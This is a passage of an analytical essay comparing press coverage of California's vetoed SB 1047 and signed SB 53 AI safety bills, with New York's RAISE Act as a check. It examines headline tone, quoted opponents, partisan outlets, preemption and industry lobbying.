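The kind of opponent changed more. In 2024, Axios quoted Google and OpenAI thanking Newsom for the veto, then Pelosi, and then Wiener under the label "The other side". In its SB 53 story, Axios quoted only Newsom, Wiener and Clark, none of whom opposed the law. None of the five signing stories quotes a frontier developer opposing the law. The objections come from a trade association, a business group and an investment firm.

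Fortune, by contrast, showed more disagreement about SB 53 than about SB 1047, although its SB 53 headline was calmer. Brice's story on SB 1047 quoted only Newsom, Wiener and Musk directly, though it paraphrased the objections of OpenAI and Fei-Fei Li. Nolan quoted eight people or companies on SB 53, including McCune, who thought the law went too far, and Brundage, who wanted stronger rules. Nolan also described the industry's reaction as "divided".

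Companies spoke more openly in 2024 than in 2025, but reporters disagreed about Anthropic's position on SB 1047. AP listed the company among the bill's "proponents", Axios described cautious support, and Brice wrote that Anthropic had declined to explicitly support or oppose the final version. Axios's description best fits Anthropic's guarded letter to Newsom. AP was wrong to present that letter as an endorsement, and some reporters in 2025 made a similar mistake when they described companies that had stayed silent as opponents.

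Both camps also gave reporters more colorful material in 2024. The Los Angeles Times reported that more than 125 actors, producers and other entertainment figures had signed a letter asking Newsom to sign SB 1047, and that the Chamber of Progress had released an AI-generated rock song asking him to "veto the chains that hold us down". The paper also disclosed that its editorial board had supported the bill. Newsom told an audience that SB 1047 had "created its own weather system". SB 53 had no comparable celebrity campaign in these stories, and a private meeting in Wiener's office gave reporters less to describe.

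It is harder to tell whether SB 1047 attracted more stories. Tony Samp, head of AI policy at the law firm DLA Piper, told Roll Call, a newspaper that covers Congress, that the veto "received all the attention" while Newsom signed 17 other AI bills. This suggests that SB 1047 stood out among that year's bills, but it is one lawyer's impression. At least 18 outlets covered the signing of SB 53, but without a count made the same way for the veto, it is unclear whether interest had fallen.

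### Left-leaning and right-leaning outlets

None of the seven pairs comes from a conservative outlet, so they cannot show whether coverage became less polarized. Two stories about the veto show only a little of the 2024 coverage. The conservative Washington Examiner's *Newsom vetos ‘well-intentioned’ AI safety bill* (2024) quotes Newsom's compliment to the bill in its headline, and its first sentence mentions his promise to keep working on a law. AllSides, a site that rates outlets' politics, reproduces the opening of a story from an outlet it rates "Lean Left". That opening calls the bill "contentious" and reports that it had divided the AI industry and drawn criticism from prominent Democrats.

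The Examiner's opening does not mention the quarrel among California Democrats, which a conservative paper would have had strong reason to emphasize if outlets had followed party politics. Two openings are far too few for a general conclusion, but they suggest that the loudest coverage in 2024 may not have been the most partisan.

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* offers broader evidence from online news published between January 2022 and October 2024. That period includes the veto of SB 1047 but ends before legislators introduced SB 53. The American sample has 7,893 articles from 69 outlets. The researchers sorted the outlets from politically left to right using ratings by the website Media Bias Fact Check. They had the language model GPT-4o summarize the harms of AI that each article described, then sort those harms into seven kinds of risk. On 300 examples that the researchers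 also sorted by hand, the model scored 0.90 out of 1 on a measure that counts both missed cases and false alarms.

| Kind of risk | Share of articles in left-wing outlets | Share of articles in right-wing outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 36.7% | 25.7% |
| Misuse by malicious actors | 36.2% | 43.1% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 24.9% | 36.1% |
| Misinformation | 21.6% | 20.8% |

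Left-wing and right-wing outlets could mention a type of harm at similar rates but have opposite concerns. Under misuse, right-wing outlets wrote about governments making AI "woke", while left-wing outlets wrote about AI spreading far-right ideas. Under discrimination, right-wing outlets were concerned with bias against conservatives, and left-wing outlets with problems such as mortgage software that treated applicants of color unfairly. Moderate outlets did not always fall between the extremes. For example, right-of-center outlets mentioned socioeconomic and environmental harm in 40.2 percent of their articles, more than any other group.

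SB 53 and the RAISE Act deal with a narrower set of dangers. The researchers did not find politicized language in the closest category, which covers the safety and failures of AI systems. Left-wing outlets wrote more about unreliable chatbots, and right-wing outlets wrote more about dangerous abilities and human extinction. Left-wing outlets' stories about misuse rarely mentioned AI-assisted biological weapons. Conservative editors might therefore find a law on catastrophic risk more familiar than one on algorithmic discrimination.

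That inference should be treated cautiously because the study measured which risks outlets wrote about and gave examples of politicized language without counting how often it appeared. Only about 460 of the articles came from right-wing outlets. Across all six countries, the researchers could collect the full text of just 17.5 percent of the articles they had identified, partly because of paywalls, so subscription newspapers are probably underrepresented. An outlet can also describe extinction risk without partisan language but use such language when it covers a Democratic governor signing a law about that risk.

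The earlier research that the paper summarizes is no more decisive. A 2018 British study found that right-leaning outlets emphasized economics and geopolitics while left-leaning ones emphasized ethics, but a later study of headlines about ChatGPT and AI found no strong polarization. In a larger study, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), the same team, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, collected 42,853 articles from 27 countries and again found that concerns varied with an outlet's politics. Existential risks ranked fifth of six categories in prominence. The second study is not an independent check on the first because the team gathered both samples over the same months with the same tool.

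### Why the tone changed

The simplest explanation for the milder headlines is that a signature angers fewer people than a veto. Much of the harsh language in the 2024 stories came from supporters of SB 1047, which Newsom had just vetoed. Wiener called the veto "a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations" in both AP's story and the Los Angeles Times. The nonprofit Accountable Tech told Axios that it was "a massive giveaway to Big Tech companies". When Newsom signed SB 53, the same side responded with thanks.

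NPR's coverage of SB 1047 gives this explanation some support. After legislators passed the bill, Myrow's story had a neutral headline about California possibly becoming the first state to require standards for powerful models. A month later, MPR News ran *California Gov. Newsom vetoes AI safety bill that divided Silicon Valley* (2024). The bill had not changed between the two headlines, and Silicon Valley was already divided over it in August. But different people probably wrote the headlines, and one pair is not enough to show how much of the contrast with SB 53 comes from the type of event.

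#### Milder provisions

The bills gave reporters different things to write about. Bloomberg wrote that SB 1047 would have been among the first to hold developers accountable for severe harm, and Wiener told reporters in 2025 that SB 53 focused on transparency rather than liability, as Nolan noted. Most of the companies already publish the documents SB 53 covers, which makes it hard to call the bill "contentious" in a headline.

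Describing a bill as mild did not by itself prevent opposition. According to Brice, Wiener had also called SB 1047 a "light-touch" measure in line with companies' voluntary commitments. An Assembly committee later used the same term for SB 53. The companies fought SB 1047, which included liability, but mostly stayed quiet about SB 53, which did not. This suggests that they were reacting to what the bills contained rather than how they were described.

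SB 53's own history suggests the same thing. When legislators added audits in July 2025, Bloomberg Law titled its story *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition*. By September the audits and the higher fines were gone, and Bloomberg Law's headline on the signing mentioned only disclosure requirements. The governor had also signed the bill by then, so the change in provisions cannot fully explain the difference in headlines.

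A calm description can still make the law sound much tougher than it is. The United States Studies Centre, a research center at the University of Sydney, summarized SB 53 in even prose as a set of transparency obligations, but wrongly gave the maximum fine as $10 million for repeated violations. It also wrote that serious incidents must be disclosed to the public, when the public gets only an anonymized yearly summary.

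#### The governor's expert group

Newsom announced the expert group on the day of the veto, so reporters in 2024 could mention it as a possible way to resolve the dispute. By the time he signed SB 53, coverage presented the group as part of the law's origin. Gutierrez wrote that its work became the basis for SB 53, and AP reported supporters' claim that the law incorporated its recommendations. The Governor's office promoted this account, which made the law look like the product of study rather than a lobbying fight.

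The group also included Li, a critic of SB 1047. Brice had described her as a "vocal opponent" of that bill and mentioned that her startup, World Labs, had raised $230 million. AP also reported her opposition in its veto story. In its SB 53 story, AP introduced her only as an "AI pioneer" whom Newsom had asked for advice, which was accurate but left out one of the more interesting conflicts in the history.

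But trade groups were still asking Newsom for a veto in September, after the experts had published their report in June 2025. The report probably mattered more to Newsom than to the industry, because he could sign a bill that followed his own advisers. If he had vetoed SB 53, the headlines would not have been calm.

#### Quieter companies

Companies opposed SB 53 less openly than SB 1047, which best explains the coverage readers saw. OpenAI had urged Newsom not to sign SB 1047 and warned that businesses might leave California, according to Brice. No frontier developer publicly asked him to veto SB 53. AP wrote that "some tech companies" had opposed the law but didn't name or quote any, and Gutierrez mentioned Meta and OpenAI only as opponents of SB 1047.

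This explanation overlaps with the milder provisions, which gave companies less to fight about. Companies also had other ways to fight. OpenAI had asked for an alternative route to compliance and subpoenaed one of the bill's sponsors, and Meta had started a super PAC. Some of the calm therefore reflects a dispute that had become harder to see, and the large drop in hostility in public statements might have looked smaller to someone who could watch the lobbying.

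#### Fewer Democratic opponents

The clearest change in the comparison is in the coverage of Democratic opposition. All five full veto stories mention a Democratic member of Congress who opposed SB 1047. Four name Pelosi, and KQED quotes Lofgren, who wanted the federal government to handle the issue. None of the five signing stories mentions a Democrat against SB 53, although KQED says the earlier bill had "spooked" Pelosi.

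The split among Democrats over SB 1047 mattered to coverage because a quarrel within the governing party interests even readers who do not care about AI. Roll Call quoted a letter from eight California Democrats in the House, who argued that developers could not completely control what users do with their products and that trying to certify outcomes might violate users' privacy. Their involvement made a technical dispute political as well. Newsom told the Los Angeles Times that the bill had "divided so many folks".

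Votes in the state legislature explain much less of any difference in tone. Senator Scott Wiener's office stressed in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom’s Decision* that SB 53 had passed with bipartisan support, but MPR News reported that legislators had also passed SB 1047 "overwhelmingly". The 2024 dispute among Democrats was mostly between those in Sacramento and those in Washington.

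#### The argument over preemption

By 2025, part of the dispute had moved from the contents of the bill to whether states should regulate AI developers at all. Lima-Strong wrote that SB 53 could become a template for other states if lawmakers in Washington did not preempt it. In his signing message, which Axios quoted, Newsom accepted that California would need to adjust its rules if Congress adopted standards at least as strong.

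OpenAI and Lofgren had already made the federal argument against SB 1047. Since then, Republicans in Congress had tried to ban state AI rules, and the Trump administration was pressing for a pause. Reporters could now treat the fight over whether states should regulate AI as the main conflict, which left less room for complaints about the bill's reporting duties or fines.

This probably did not make the coverage calmer overall. The most warlike sentence in the SB 53 stories, in The New York Times, is about the industry's fight with the states. Preemption also added a partisan side to the story. The 2024 stories by AP and Axios mention no Republican politician, while both outlets' 2025 stories mention the Trump administration and Republicans' opposition to state rules. So reporters may have described SB 53 more calmly than SB 1047 but left readers with a stronger sense that AI regulation divides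 the parties.

### New York as a check

A focus on disclosure was not enough to calm the press. Reporters covered the RAISE Act as a lobbying fight for six months, even though it shared that focus with SB 53 and specialists thought the two bills were alike. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) wrote in October that SB 53 "mirrors a similar measure" awaiting Hochul's decision, and Bloomberg Law also called the New York bill similar.

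Bloomberg Law covered the signing of both bills. Its SB 53 headline was about disclosure requirements, while its RAISE Act headline described a bill "Opposed by Tech Industry". By then Hochul had agreed to replace most of the New York text with California's, so the two laws would end up nearly identical. The RAISE Act headline reflected the months of lobbying before that deal. Since both headlines were about signings, the difference also weakens the idea that SB 53's coverage was calm simply because the governor had signed it.

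The June text, which the industry had spent those months fighting, also contained a release ban and high fines, the parts most like SB 1047. Descriptions of it as only a transparency bill left these out. After Hochul removed the release ban and cut the fines, Tech:NYC was satisfied, and OpenAI and Anthropic said they supported the act. This is good evidence that those provisions had caused much of the opposition.

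The release ban probably mattered more than the fines. The two developers welcomed the final deal even though it allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations, three times California's maximum. But we don't know whether they would have accepted the original $30 million without the ban, and Hochul changed the coverage threshold at the same time, so the effects of these changes can't be separated.

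Unlike Newsom, Hochul also had no expert group whose advice the bill could follow. She did not reveal her decision for months, which gave each side a reason to keep campaigning, and public records let reporters put figures on that campaign. Trump's order against state AI laws came out shortly before she signed. Any of these could have made the coverage more heated, even if the bill had been as mild as SB 53 from the start.

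Alex Bores's run for Congress cannot explain the early fight. Investors and startups were planning their campaign before the legislature voted in June 2025, and the super PAC Leading the Future did not name Bores as a target until November. His candidacy does help explain why the story grew afterwards, because the super PAC could spend money against him.

It also explains why the conflict continued after the provisions were gone. The groups were still spending millions on the race in June 2026, nearly three months after Hochul signed the milder text. Stories about the New York law from the summer of 2025 are therefore better evidence of how the industry reacted to a release ban than stories from 2026, which mostly reflect how reporters cover an expensive primary.
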